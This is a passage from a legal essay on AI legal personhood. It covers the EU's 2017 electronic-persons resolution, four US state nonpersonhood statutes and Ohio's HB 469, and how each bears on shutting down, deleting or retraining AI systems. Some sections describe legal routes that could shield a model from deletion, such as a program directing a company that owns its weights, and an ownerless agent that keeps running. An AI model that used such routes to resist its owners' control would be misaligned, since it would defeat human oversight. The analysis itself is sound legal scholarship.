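The belief that the proposal was about rights has some basis in its history. Mady Delvaux, a socialist member from Luxembourg, wrote the European Parliament's draft report of May 2016, which described electronic persons as having "specific rights and obligations" but did not list the rights. The draft also proposed a fund that, besides compensating victims, could make investments and receive donations or payments for a robot's services, all "in the interests of the robot".

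The final text dropped both the reference to rights and the robot's interests. As a result, the adopted paragraph says that a fund would "not only" guarantee compensation, without saying what else it would do. Parliament also reversed the draft's rule that the more autonomous a robot was, the less responsibility other parties would bear. In the adopted version, greater autonomy increases the responsibility of whoever trained the robot.

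This last change affects control as well as compensation. The draft rule would have let a company reduce its liability by giving a robot more independence. A company that trains a robot to act on its own now has more reason, under the adopted rule, to make sure it can stop the robot.

### What the resolution would have meant for shutdown

The resolution does not give a robot a right to continued existence or stop its owner from switching it off, wiping it or retraining it. It mentions a robot's existence only in a footnote, which reproduces the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Under one of these laws, a robot must protect itself unless this conflicts with human safety or human orders. The Parliament treated the laws as guidance for designers, producers and operators, because nobody could convert them into machine code.

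The Parliament also considered it essential to "guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". An annexed charter contained a code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. Under the model licence, designers "should integrate obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" that are "consistent with reasonable design objectives". According to an announcement on the website of FIAMC, a federation of Catholic doctors, committee members explained when they approved the text that the switches would let people turn robots off in emergencies.

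The condition about design objectives allows exceptions. The maker of a surgical robot, for instance, might reasonably want it to withdraw its instruments before it stops. Designers did not have to fit a switch at all, because the charter was only a set of principles for the Commission to take into account and the engineers' code was expressly voluntary. A kill switch also only suspends a robot. Owners kept their ordinary powers to delete or retrain one, apart from a line in the users' licence against turning a robot into a weapon.

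The Parliament also wanted closer monitoring. It proposed that advanced robots carry a "black box" recording every transaction and the logic behind their decisions, and that investigators have access to the source code and input data after an accident. The resolution discusses privacy at length, but it protects the privacy of the people around the robot rather than that of the robot itself.

Only one passage in the resolution treats switching a machine off as a danger. It concerns devices inside the human body, where hacking a device, turning it off or wiping its memory could injure or kill the patient. The Parliament therefore wanted such systems protected, and it suggested that independent bodies keep the means to maintain them if the supplier stopped doing so. These protections could hinder a shutdown far more than electronic personality would have, and they would rest on the patient's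 rights.

### A registered robot injures someone

Suppose a delivery robot registered as an electronic person knocks down a pedestrian and breaks her hip. Her losses come to €200,000. The courier company that owns the robot wants to scrap it.

Under the ordinary rules she would sue the company, or the manufacturer if she could prove a defect. If the robot were an electronic person, it would owe her compensation itself. She could use its registration number to find the fund linked to it. If the robot was insured, the insurer would pay, and if the insurance did not cover the accident, she could claim against the fund.

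The Parliament left open whether she would recover the full amount. It suggested limited liability for contributors to the fund, but it also said that a future law should not restrict compensation, except for property damage, merely because a robot had caused the harm. This most naturally means that a limit could apply to a dented car but not to a broken hip. If only €50,000 was available from the fund, somebody else, presumably the courier company or the manufacturer, would have to pay the other €150,000. In that case, the robot's personality would have let her sue one more defendant without increasing the amount she recovered.

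The company could switch the robot off immediately, since electronic personality as the Parliament described it did not include a right to liberty or to life. Scrapping the robot would be more awkward, because the pedestrian's defendant would cease to exist. The law has a procedure for paying a company's debts before it dissolves, but the resolution has none for an electronic person. Her claim on the fund should survive, because the Parliament had in mind funds that covered many robots. A well-drafted law would keep the registration open until somebody had paid her, and a court could order the company to preserve the black box in the meantime. These measures might delay the scrapping, but they would exist for her benefit, and she could waive them.

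Nobody would have standing to object for the robot's sake. The 2016 draft might have made this less certain. If a fund existed partly to serve the robot's interests, its manager could have argued that those interests included not being scrapped, and could perhaps have spent the fund's money suing to prevent it.

Scrapping the machine might also fail to stop the system that controlled it. The Parliament's definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support". A commentary on Robohub criticised the report for concentrating on robots' bodies, because software makes robots autonomous and may run in the cloud or in another country. If one faulty model controlled a thousand delivery robots, the register might list a thousand electronic persons, and destroying one robot would leave the same model controlling the rest.

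### The open letter of 2018

In spring 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter urging the Commission not to create electronic persons. Early reports counted 156 signatories, among them the roboticists Noel Sharkey and Raja Chatila. By June the letter had 257, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), whose author had also signed. Euronews (2018) reported that the letter called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

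The signatories first denied that there was a gap to fill. They thought that the Parliament had overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do and had misunderstood what it means for a robot to be unpredictable or to learn. RENFORCE Blog adds that, although the Parliament defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out independently of external control or influence, somebody has to build every robot. It reports that two participants at a seminar in Utrecht said the human involvement could still be traced.

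The letter then rejected three existing legal models for a robot's status. If robots had the status of natural persons, they would hold human rights, including rights to dignity, integrity, remuneration and citizenship, which the signatories thought would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. A right to integrity would be the most direct obstacle to deletion or retraining. The company model would not work, they said, because a company has people who represent and direct it and a robot does not. The letter, reprinted in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, rejected the trust model because trusts are complex, would not settle who is liable, and would still need a human trustee as a last resort.

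The argument about natural persons is the weakest criticism of the resolution, because the Parliament had not proposed treating robots as natural persons. James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, told Gizmodo Australia that the argument was circular, since it amounted to saying that giving a robot human rights would violate human rights. Hughes agreed that the robots of 2018 had no claim to rights but did not want to rule out rights for future robots. The signatories could reply that human rights treaties exist to protect human beings, but that would only show that the treaties do not require rights for robots.

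The objection to the company model is better, but it depends on how a legislature designs the new status, since a law could require every electronic person to have a human director. Delvaux's critics also had to allow for a status that copied none of the three models, because the Parliament had asked about a "specific" one. Their strongest argument against that proposal was their first, that existing law could already make someone pay.

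### The defenders' replies

Delvaux answered the letter in April 2018. According to Hansens's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she said that Parliament had never meant to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status. This is a fair account of what Parliament adopted, though it omits the "specific rights" in her own first draft. She herself preferred to place liability on the person best able to prevent the risk, so the proposal's best-known sponsor did not favour electronic personhood.

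Papakonstantinou and De Hert (2020), in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, defended the idea, arguing that it would make compensation easier to obtain. A consumer harmed by an AI system may face a chain of developers and operators in several countries, and need an expensive lawyer to untangle their contracts with one another. If the system were a legal person, the consumer would have one identifiable, local opponent. They also argued that a legal person does not need a human mind, since companies do not have one, and that human beings would run AI persons as they run companies. The rules for AI persons could then differ between branches of law, such as tax and employment.

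Having a single defendant would be an advantage, but a register and compulsory insurance could provide one without creating a new legal person. Chesterman warns that a manufacturer could tell victims to claim from the machine, which would be "an empty formality" if the machine owned nothing. The Parliament's electronic persons would have been backed by a fund or an insurer, but then the fund or insurer would be paying the victims, whether or not the machine was a person. Kate Darling, a specialist in robot ethics, told Gizmodo Australia that personhood would also give manufacturers the wrong incentives, and pointed out that the law does not hold a cat responsible for its autonomous decisions.

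Papakonstantinou and De Hert accept that companies might use AI persons to escape liability, perhaps with self-driving cars or in military operations, and suggest that personhood should not be available in such cases. But the Parliament had named the car industry as the sector in most urgent need of new rules, so the exception would remove one of the main uses the proposal was supposed to have.

### From electronic persons to duties on companies

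The Commission never proposed electronic personality. The National Law Review reported that it responded in May 2017 with work on product liability and safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding. The Commission might have lacked the power to go further. At the Utrecht seminar, Sybe de Vries, a specialist in EU law, doubted that the EU's authority to harmonise national laws for the single market would easily support an entirely new civil law regime for robots.

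In November 2019 an expert group advising the Commission concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, because existing persons and organisations could answer for any harm the systems caused. The group added that an electronic person would need assets of its own to pay claims, which would in effect cap liability. It expected victims to try to avoid the cap by suing the people behind the machine.

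Parliament changed its position in October 2020, when it passed the resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 votes to 25. Parliament now considered it "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Where nobody could trace the harm to a particular human decision, the law could hold liable those who create, maintain or control the risk. Under the draft regulation attached to the resolution, AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience, and their "sole task" is to serve humanity.

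The new plan placed liability on operators, meaning those who control the risk of running a system and benefit from it, or who supply its data and continuing technical support. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. If a system had several operators, each would be liable for the whole loss and could then recover shares from the others, so the victim would not have to work out how their contracts divided responsibility. The Parliament also rejected a publicly funded EU compensation fund. The injured pedestrian would have a claim against the courier company and its insurer. The company would also have a financial reason to switch off a robot that had become dangerous, because it would have to pay for the next accident.

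The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, likewise places its duties on the companies and other people who develop, supply or use AI systems, and gives the systems no legal personality. Its rules for high-risk systems call for a design that lets human overseers interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. This idea appeared in a voluntary charter in 2017 and is now part of EU legislation. The Commission can also have a general-purpose model withdrawn by acting against its provider, and the model has no right to be heard first.

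The EU has found it harder to agree on rules for compensation than on rules for safety. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive, much more modest than the Parliament's plan. It would have helped victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

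A new product liability directive partly closes the gap that the Parliament described. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale, which was one of the Parliament's main worries in 2017. Courts can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Someone injured by a system that was not defective must still rely on national law.

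The EU institutions have not revived electronic personality, and the Parliament rejected it when it mentioned the idea in 2020. Ehrett (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* that the idea has not resurfaced in later resolutions, which is correct apart from that mention. Scholars still discuss it. Baeyaert (2025), for example, does so alongside the AI Act in *Beyond Personhood*. The closest Europe has come to a revival was outside the EU, in September 2025, when Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement. The presidential decree made the prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for setting up and running Diella.

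## The enacted statutes: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws against legal personhood for AI, whereas the EU dropped the idea of electronic persons without forbidding it. Liebman calls the Idaho and Utah laws "nonpersonhood statutes", a convenient name for all four. The laws declare that AI systems are not legal persons or may not become so, and three also cover animals and nature. They change little today because AI systems are already property, but they would matter if somebody claimed that a system had rights of its own.

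The dates and votes below for Idaho and Utah come from Liebman. Those for North Dakota come from the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) and the bill tracker BillTrack50, and those for Tennessee come from another tracker, FastDemocracy's *HB 849*.

| State | Law | Date | House vote | Senate vote | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | House Bill 720, now Idaho Code § 5-346 | Signed 31 March 2022, in force 1 July 2022 | 50–17 | 30–5 | AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements, inanimate objects |
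| North Dakota | House Bill 1361, now Century Code § 1-01-49(17) | Signed 12 April 2023 | 85–5 | 47–0 | AI, animals, environmental elements, inanimate objects |
| Utah | House Bill 249, now Utah Code § 63G-32-102 | Signed 20 March 2024 | 58–11 | 19–6 | AI, nonhuman animals, plants, objects, land, water, weather and more |
| Tennessee | Senate Bill 837, now Public Chapter 781 | Became a public chapter on 28 April 2026 | 93–2 | 26–6 | AI, algorithms, software, hardware, any type of machine |

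### Two prohibitions and two definitions

Under Idaho's statute, AI and the other things it lists "shall not be granted personhood", whatever other state law provides. A second sentence preserves the status of any municipality, company or other entity that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022. The statute does not define "personhood" or "artificial intelligence". Blomquist, Long and Gladd's *Idaho Legislation* reproduces it under its chapter heading, "Parties to Actions", which suggests that its main target is lawsuits brought in the name of a non-human. The first draft denied personhood to "animals" rather than "nonhuman animals", which on its face included human beings, and it did not protect companies. Its sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, brought back a corrected bill within a week.

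Utah's law is more precise. It bars any "governmental entity" from granting or recognising legal personhood for anything on its list. Governmental entities include the courts, the legislature, local governments, and agencies that make rules or decide cases. "Legal personhood" means the rights and obligations that state law gives to an individual or to any other kind of person, so an AI system can have neither a human being's status nor a company's. The ban on recognising personhood rules out the argument that a court which accepts an AI system as a natural person grants it nothing and only acknowledges what it already is. Idaho's law mentions only granting, so it leaves a little room for that argument.

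The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, as introduced, would have denied AI, animals, nature, corporations and governments personhood "or any right personhood entails". It exempted existing companies, but on its face no company formed later could have been a legal person in the state. According to the North Dakota House Human Services Committee's *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023), the state's Catholic Conference opposed the bill at a Senate hearing on 6 March. Two days later the Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the whole text with an amendment to the state code's general definition of "person", which now covers individuals, organisations and governments and expressly excludes AI. Under the North Dakota Century Code's *General Principles and Definitions*, this definition applies unless the context requires otherwise or a particular law defines the word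 differently.

People often misdescribe the law. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) reported that it barred legal personhood for AI. That overstates its effect, because a definition does not prohibit a court or a later legislature from doing anything. Liebman understates it by describing the final text as a general definition without mentioning that it excludes AI by name.

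Tennessee's law is also a definition, and the only one of the four that deals solely with machines. According to FastDemocracy's summary of the enacted text, "person" in the Tennessee Code does not include AI, a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware or any type of machine. LegiList's *SB 837* shows that the bill as filed in 2025 would also have defined "life", "natural person" and "human being", with "human being" including the unborn from fertilisation. The Senate removed those definitions on 6 April 2026.

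In North Dakota and Tennessee, the effect of the definition depends on where the word "person" appears. An AI system cannot use a state statute that lets "any person" sue over a deceptive business practice, but the definition does not control the state constitution or judge-made common law. A defendant in North Dakota would certainly cite the code's provision that there is no common law on a point the code has settled. The plaintiff would reply that the code has settled only what the word means when the code uses it. A judge in either state who accepted an AI system as a person at common law would be defying the legislature's evident wishes but would not be contradicting the statute's wording.

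### From rivers to chatbots

The early laws were aimed mainly at rivers and livestock, and AI was a minor item in them. Florida had set an example in 2020, when it barred its local governments from recognising rights in nature after residents of one county tried to secure rights for two rivers. In Idaho, Nichols told a Senate committee that the agriculture industry had brought her the issue because it feared that personhood for farm animals would disrupt its business. She conceded that nobody was seeking nonhuman personhood in the state and called her bill "proactive".

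Nichols gave her colleagues three examples of the danger, and Liebman found that she had misdescribed all of them. The first was an oak in Athens, Georgia, which according to local legend owns itself under a deed of 1832. Nichols said it had received personhood along with the house and everything around it, but no judge has ruled on the tree's status. The second was Sandra, an orangutan who moved from Argentina to a Florida sanctuary. Nichols said Sandra moved under an agreement that she would keep her personhood, but there was no such agreement, and an Argentine appeal court had already set aside the ruling that made her a person. The third example, the only one involving machines, was a brothel staffed by robots that a Canadian company had planned to open in Houston in 2018. Nichols said the robots were about to get workers' rights, but the city banned the business, and Liebman found no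 sign that anyone had mentioned rights for the robots.

AI is first on Utah's list of non-persons but barely appears in Liebman's account of the debate there. Representative Walt Brooks, the sponsor, got the idea from a constituent and at first thought it was silly. He later cited a river in Brazil, Happy the elephant and the treatment of dairy cows. Several opponents worried about the Great Salt Lake, and one cited a survey in which 60 per cent of Utahns supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting it.

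North Dakotans talked more about machines, although rivers also came up. Representative Cole Christensen, the bill's sponsor, told the House committee that he had read one article about granting personhood to nature and another suggesting that an AI system might qualify as a legal person if the law accepted it as an inventor. Richard Jensen, an electrical engineer, submitted a written statement that, unusually, connected personhood with deletion. He warned that if there was no person or bank account to sue, an AI system might operate without liability and without any "ability to delete it for violation of laws". He also expected an AI system with personhood in South Dakota to have rights in North Dakota.

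By 2026 the emphasis had reversed, and Tennessee's bill left out rivers and animals. The Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) justified the bill with the examples in its title. The politics may have changed as well. In Idaho and Utah, nearly all Republicans were in favour and most Democrats were against, and Liebman sees the laws as part of a conservative resistance to extending legal personhood. That explanation fits North Dakota's final text less well, because all 47 state senators voted for it.

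### What the laws close and what they leave open

The laws mainly remove uncertainty for an owner who wants to stop a system. In Idaho or Utah, a claim that depends on the system being a person should fail before any state court or agency, whether the owner plans to suspend, delete, retrain or monitor it. In North Dakota and Tennessee, such a claim should fail if it relies on a statute about "persons". None of the four laws gives an owner a new power or requires a developer to build a way of stopping a system or to use it in an emergency.

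A later legislature can repeal any of these statutes by an ordinary vote. Utah's law lists the legislature among the bodies it binds, but one legislature cannot bind the next, so a new statute giving AI systems rights would override it. State constitutions also rank above statutes. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which sued on behalf of Happy the elephant, challenged Utah's law in January 2025, arguing among other things that it violated the separation of powers. The trial court dismissed the case that May as unsuitable for a court to decide, so it did not rule on the constitutional arguments.

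Federal law takes precedence over these state statutes. If Congress let AI systems sue over their deletion, or the US Supreme Court held that one was a person under the Fourteenth Amendment, Idaho's courts would have to follow. Until then, Idaho's law may also affect cases in federal court. Under the federal rules of procedure, the law of the state where the court sits generally determines whether a party that is neither a human being nor a corporation can sue. A federal judge in Boise would therefore probably dismiss a claim brought in a model's name unless Congress had authorized it.

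The laws have much less effect on developers elsewhere, and the companies that build the leading American models have their headquarters outside these four states, mostly in California. If California allowed a model to sue and a court there ordered the developer to keep the model's weights, the developer would have to obey even if its servers were in Utah. Jensen's fear about South Dakota has some basis, because the US Constitution generally requires states to honour one another's final judgments, even when they reject the policy behind them.

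The laws also allow legislatures to protect something without making it a person. Idaho's cruelty law already protects animals this way, and a legislature could extend similar protection to model weights. In the Utah debate, Senator Michael Kennedy similarly said that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to be "functional" without making it a person.

It is less clear whether a court could grant such a protection on its own. Liebman considers three ways to read the laws. If they forbid giving a non-human any incident of personhood, they contradict the two states' own animal cruelty laws. If they forbid only the complete set, they forbid very little, since young children lack some of the incidents and are still persons. If they forbid granting enough incidents to make something a person, nobody knows how many that is. Liebman asks whether a judge could give a sentient robot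 a right to a power source but not a right to own property. Such a right to power would be a serious obstacle to suspending the robot, so leaving this unclear is a large gap in a law meant to settle the matter. In practice, a state judge would probably read the prohibition broadly and leave any exception to the legislature.

### A deletion in Boise

Suppose a company in Boise that runs a companion chatbot announces that in two weeks it will delete the model's weights and users' stored conversations. Three hundred subscribers form a group and ask an Idaho court for an injunction.

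They sue first in the model's name, with one of the subscribers as its next friend. The company cites § 5-346 and asks the judge to dismiss the case. The group could reply that it wants the court to recognise a person, not to grant personhood, or that it is asking only for standing, which is one of many incidents of personhood. The first reply depends entirely on the word "grant". The second is weakened by the statute's placement among the rules on who can be a party to a lawsuit. The judge would very probably dismiss the case.

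The group might well have lost without the statute, since American courts have rejected animals as plaintiffs on similar grounds, but the statute saves the company time. In a state with no such law, the legal question would be open, and a judge might order the company to keep the weights while the two sides argued it, perhaps through an appeal. In Idaho the claim is so weak that even a brief order would be hard to justify.

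The subscribers then sue in their own names. They are human beings, so § 5-346 is irrelevant. They have paid for a year in advance, and the company's advertisements promised that their companions would always be there, so they claim breach of contract and deceptive advertising. The company offers refunds, which would settle most subscription disputes. But these users can argue that money cannot replace a companion shaped by three years of conversation, and courts do sometimes order a company to perform a contract for something unique. If the judge found this argument plausible, the most likely order would require the company to keep the weights and the conversations until trial. The company could still suspend the chatbot. It would also have a good defence if the subscribers had agreed to terms that let it end the service at any time.

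This order would preserve the model for months under Idaho law, even though the same court had refused to hear the model itself. Other people might have a stronger claim to the weights than the subscribers do. The parents of a child who died after using the chatbot, for example, could ask the court to preserve the model as evidence against the company.

### Arguments over the laws

The most practical argument for these laws is that they provide certainty. Representative Norm Thurston told the Utah committee that personhood for animals would create a "morass of problems", such as guardianship, when the state already had other ways to protect them. The argument applies easily to AI, where a court would also have to decide what to do about copies. Courts have repeatedly said that legislatures should decide the question, and in these states they have. A statute also prevents courts from gradually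 extending personhood without anyone having planned it. One judge might let a system hold a bank account, a second might let it sue to protect the money, and a third might forbid its deletion because the lawsuit would then have no claimant.

Defenders also want to keep humans accountable for what machines do. Nichols gave "individual accountability" as one of Idaho's reasons in an email to the law professor Sital Kalantry. Her article *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (2025) also opposes personhood for AI. Like Chesterman, Kalantry warns that if an AI system had the legal status of a company, the people it harmed might have to seek compensation from a machine that could not pay. Courts sometimes make a company's owners pay its debts, but too rarely for victims to rely on it.

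This is a good reason not to create AI persons, but a law against them removes only one way to avoid liability. The victim still has to establish whether the developer, the company that deployed the system or the user is liable. Kalantry points to a California law that helps more directly, by barring defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

Kalantry agrees with the result in Idaho and Utah but criticises the reasoning. The sponsors treated "person" as another word for a genetic human being, which cannot explain why companies are persons. Senator Michelle Stennett raised this inconsistency in Idaho, and Nichols answered only that the bill would not affect companies. The sponsors' theory is weak, but the laws are still workable, because a legislature may grant personhood to companies and withhold it from AI for practical reasons.

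Liebman's deeper, moral criticism is that declaring something a nonperson helps people justify exploiting it. If some future AI system could suffer, Idaho's courts would have to dismiss its claim without looking at the evidence. The legislature could still pass a welfare law or repeal the ban, but the system's supporters would have to win over a majority without first using a court case to make the facts public.

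The laws may also rule out kinds of personhood that would make AI systems easier to hold to account. Utah's law covers obligations as well as rights, so a Utah court could not treat an AI system as a defendant in its own right. In Kaste (2026), *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, Forrest says there is "a hole in the law" when an AI agent does something that nobody authorised. Solum says in the same report that the law could recognise AI systems as limited-purpose persons able to sue and be sued. Losing this option matters little for shutdown, because a court that needs to stop an ownerless agent could seize the software as property, as it seizes a ship.

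Linda Halsey, in a 2024 *Idaho Law Review* article that Liebman discusses, argues that Idaho should repeal the part of its law that covers AI because it conflicts with the legal personhood of companies run by software. The two need not conflict legally. A company that leaves all its decisions to a program is still a company, and a judge would probably treat the company as the person and the program as something it owns or uses. The clause protecting entities recognised before July 2022 makes this less clear, since someone could argue that newer companies are unprotected. But a newer company is not itself an AI system, so it should not need the clause.

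On this reading, Halsey's example shows a way around the law. The program could not own property or sue, but it could direct a company that can do both. If the company owned the servers and held the rights to its copy of the weights, it could sue to stop an outsider from deleting that copy, and § 5-346 would give the outsider no defence. The company's human owners could still order a shutdown if they had kept the power to overrule the program. None of the four laws requires them to keep that power or stops a company from putting software in charge. Ohio's pending bill, however, would bar AI systems from serving as officers or managers.

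## Ohio's House Bill 469 and the declaration that AI is not sentient

Like the four enacted laws, Ohio's House Bill 469 would deny AI systems legal personhood. It would also declare that no AI system is sentient, which none of those laws does. The bill does not define sentience, but the word usually means the capacity for feelings such as pain and pleasure. Representative Thad Claggett, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 September 2025. In early December 2026 it was still in the committee he chairs, and it was due to expire at the end of that month unless the legislature passed it.

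### What the bill would do

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would add twelve sections to the state code. It defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning or problem solving, and that produces its outputs by computation. The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so a chess program and an agent that runs a business would fall under the same rules. An "owner" is anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates a system, or otherwise has authority over it. Strohacker (2025), of the legislature's research staff, notes in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* that the bill defines "emergent properties", meaning behaviour that nobody specifically programmed, but never uses the term.

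The bill's central section declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under Ohio law, regardless of any other law. It also provides that no AI system may receive any form of legal personhood or "be considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings".

The bill would bar an AI system from marrying a human being or another AI system, and from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. Any attempt to appoint one to such a role would be void. The ban on company roles would partly close a loophole left by Idaho's law, in which a program directs a company that can own property and sue. In Ohio a human being would have to hold the office, although that person could still approve whatever the program recommended.

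An AI system could not own property either, so it could not resist deletion on the ground that it owned its weights or servers. Whatever it earned or produced would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The developer, deployer and operator may be three different companies, and the bill does not rank them, so they could still argue over which was entitled to delete the system.

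Responsibility for harm would fall on the owner or user who "directed or employed" the system. Developers and manufacturers could be liable for defects, but not merely because somebody misused their product. Signal Ohio's report that the bill makes developers responsible for any harm is too simple, though a developer that also runs its model would certainly count as an owner. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself reduce anyone's liability. A parent company would be liable for violations only in certain cases, such as when it had deliberately left a subsidiary without enough money to pay damages.

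### Oversight without a shutdown rule

No clause of the bill mentions shutdown, suspension, deletion or retraining. The closest provision requires owners to "maintain proper oversight and control measures" over any system that could reasonably be expected to affect human welfare, property or public safety. An owner who fails to supervise a system adequately could be found negligent. A court might well decide that controlling a dangerous system includes being able to stop it, and an owner who could not stop it would then have trouble defending a lawsuit. But the lawsuit would normally come after somebody had been hurt. The bill does not require a stop button, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, and it does not let any official order a shutdown.

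The bill also requires developers, manufacturers and owners to "prioritize safety mechanisms". It adds that regular evaluations "may be required" but does not specify who could require them. It creates no regulator, and Meeker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, expects no direct cost to the state.

House Bill 469 could delay the deletion of a model after a serious incident. Owners or developers would have to notify the authorities of any incident that caused death, significant bodily harm or major property damage, and comply with any investigation. Investigators might want to examine the model, so an owner who deleted its weights soon afterwards would be taking a legal risk. Suspending the model would be much safer because it preserves the evidence.

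The liability rules leave a gap when no owner can be found. If an agent kept running after its owner died, as in Leibo and colleagues' example, its victims would have nobody to sue, and any attempt to hold the agent liable would be void. A judge could probably seize the software as abandoned property, but anyone who wanted it to keep running could argue that seizing it to pay the victims amounts to holding it liable. The legislature could prevent this argument by adding one sentence that allows courts to seize or disable an ownerless system.

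### Claggett's reasons and the committee hearings

Claggett's main concern is that people will blame machines for their own acts. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) reports that he wants courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". He also wants to keep humans firmly in control of machines, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban*. He has a religious reason too, the belief that human beings differ fundamentally from any machine because they bear the image of God (*imago dei*). He told Evans that a donkey that could speak would still not be human.

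The committee held three hearings in October and November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. Claggett spoke at the first. At the second, Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI and John Crisp of Falcon Forge AI supported the bill. Steinhauser said it would close a loophole that let a company deploy an AI system and then disclaim responsibility for what its "agent" had done. He also defended the marriage ban, for which Claggett had been mocked on late-night television, by arguing that a spouse may make financial and medical decisions for a partner.

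TechNet, a trade group whose members include several leading AI companies, opposed the bill at the third hearing. It said the definition of AI could cover almost any software and that the liability rules posed "an existential risk" to developers. It also considered the rules unnecessary because product liability law already dealt with defective design. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, thought the bill commendable but agreed that the definition was too broad, because it would include spellcheckers and GPS navigation. Unlike TechNet, he said existing product liability law generally does not cover software, because software is not tangible property. Ohio's statute defines a product as tangible personal property, which supports his view.

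Scott also asked for an exemption for open-source developers, and the bill's wording supports his request well. Because an "owner" includes anyone who creates a system, someone who publishes model weights might have to keep "control" over copies on thousands of strangers' computers, even though no developer can switch those copies off.

Outside the hearings, the Consumer Choice Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea* objected that the bill would weaken property rights in digital assets and hamper smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions automatically. An ordinary smart contract should be safe, because its assets would belong to whoever was responsible for the program. The objection is stronger for a pooled fund that runs on code and has thousands of participants, because it may be unclear who is responsible.

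The objections Evans reports were about which people should pay, and none was that an AI system might one day have interests of its own.

### Out of time

Claggett told Evans that amendments were coming, especially to the definition of AI. But in August 2026 the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* page still listed only the three hearings. Eight AI bills were in Claggett's committee in November. Major AI legislation was unlikely before the end of the year, according to both Ford (2026), in *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline*, and Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*. Buchanan (2026), in *What we're watching at the Ohio Statehouse as term nears end*, reported that abortion, gun rights and data centres were dominating the session's last weeks.

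Axios' *Ohio bills we're watching during the lame duck season* (2024) explains that any Ohio bill not passed by New Year's Eve must start again in the next term. HB 469 would have to get through the committee, the full House and the Senate in less than four weeks. Claggett chairs the committee, so the delay cannot be due to a hostile chairman. Trau's *Why Ohio doesn't have any artificial intelligence regulations* points to a federal executive order against "onerous" state rules on AI. A ban on personhood by itself would burden nobody, but the liability provisions might attract a federal challenge.

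### A legal choice and a claim of fact

Personhood is a legal status, so a legislature can deny it to AI systems without making a factual error, even if the choice is unwise. A declaration that AI is not sentient could be wrong, however, because Ohio law does not determine whether a system can feel pain.

A court would probably read the sentience clause as also only a rule about legal treatment. Statutes often tell courts to treat something as true for legal purposes whether or not it is, and the bill limits its declaration to the laws of the state. On this reading, the clause would apply even if an AI system were sentient, and an Ohio judge would have to disregard convincing evidence that the system was suffering.

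Claggett's bill would make the same human beings liable for the same harm without the declaration or any other reference to sentience and consciousness. A court can also refuse an AI system personhood without deciding whether it is sentient, because legal personhood does not depend on sentience. The law treats companies as legal persons even though they feel nothing, and it denies that status to animals, which feel pain.

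The declaration adds an obstacle to protections that do not depend on personhood, such as a law against cruelty. Idaho's statute leaves such protections open to AI systems, but HB 469 would rule out most of them in Ohio.

Suppose the Ohio legislature later forbids needless cruelty to "any sentient creature", mainly with farmed octopuses in mind. A prosecutor then brings a case against a company that is about to retrain a model in a way that several experts believe will make it suffer. The company could cite the declaration and ask the judge to dismiss the case at once. Otherwise, the court would have to consider whether "creature" could include a model and then hear from the experts. A company could use the declaration in the same way if a state agency tried to stretch an existing welfare rule to cover AI.

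The declaration would affect shutdown less than retraining. Cruelty laws generally let an owner have a healthy pet put down painlessly, so a similar law for AI systems would not necessarily forbid deletion. Suspension might be the kindest response to a system in distress. A welfare law would obstruct deletion only if it went beyond cruelty and required owners to preserve a system. The declaration would remove the main moral reason for such a law, but practical reasons to preserve a system would remain. A court could still order a company to keep a model's weights as evidence, and a legislature could require the same for research or for users attached to the model. Companies could also continue to preserve weights voluntarily, as Anthropic has promised to do.

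Scott proposed replacing "sentience" with "consciousness", by which he meant autonomy, reflective thought and self-awareness. He reasoned that animals are sentient, but nobody treats them as rational decision-makers. The change would make the bill narrower than he may have intended, because a law that denied AI systems reflective thought would leave open whether they could suffer, which is what matters for protection against cruelty.

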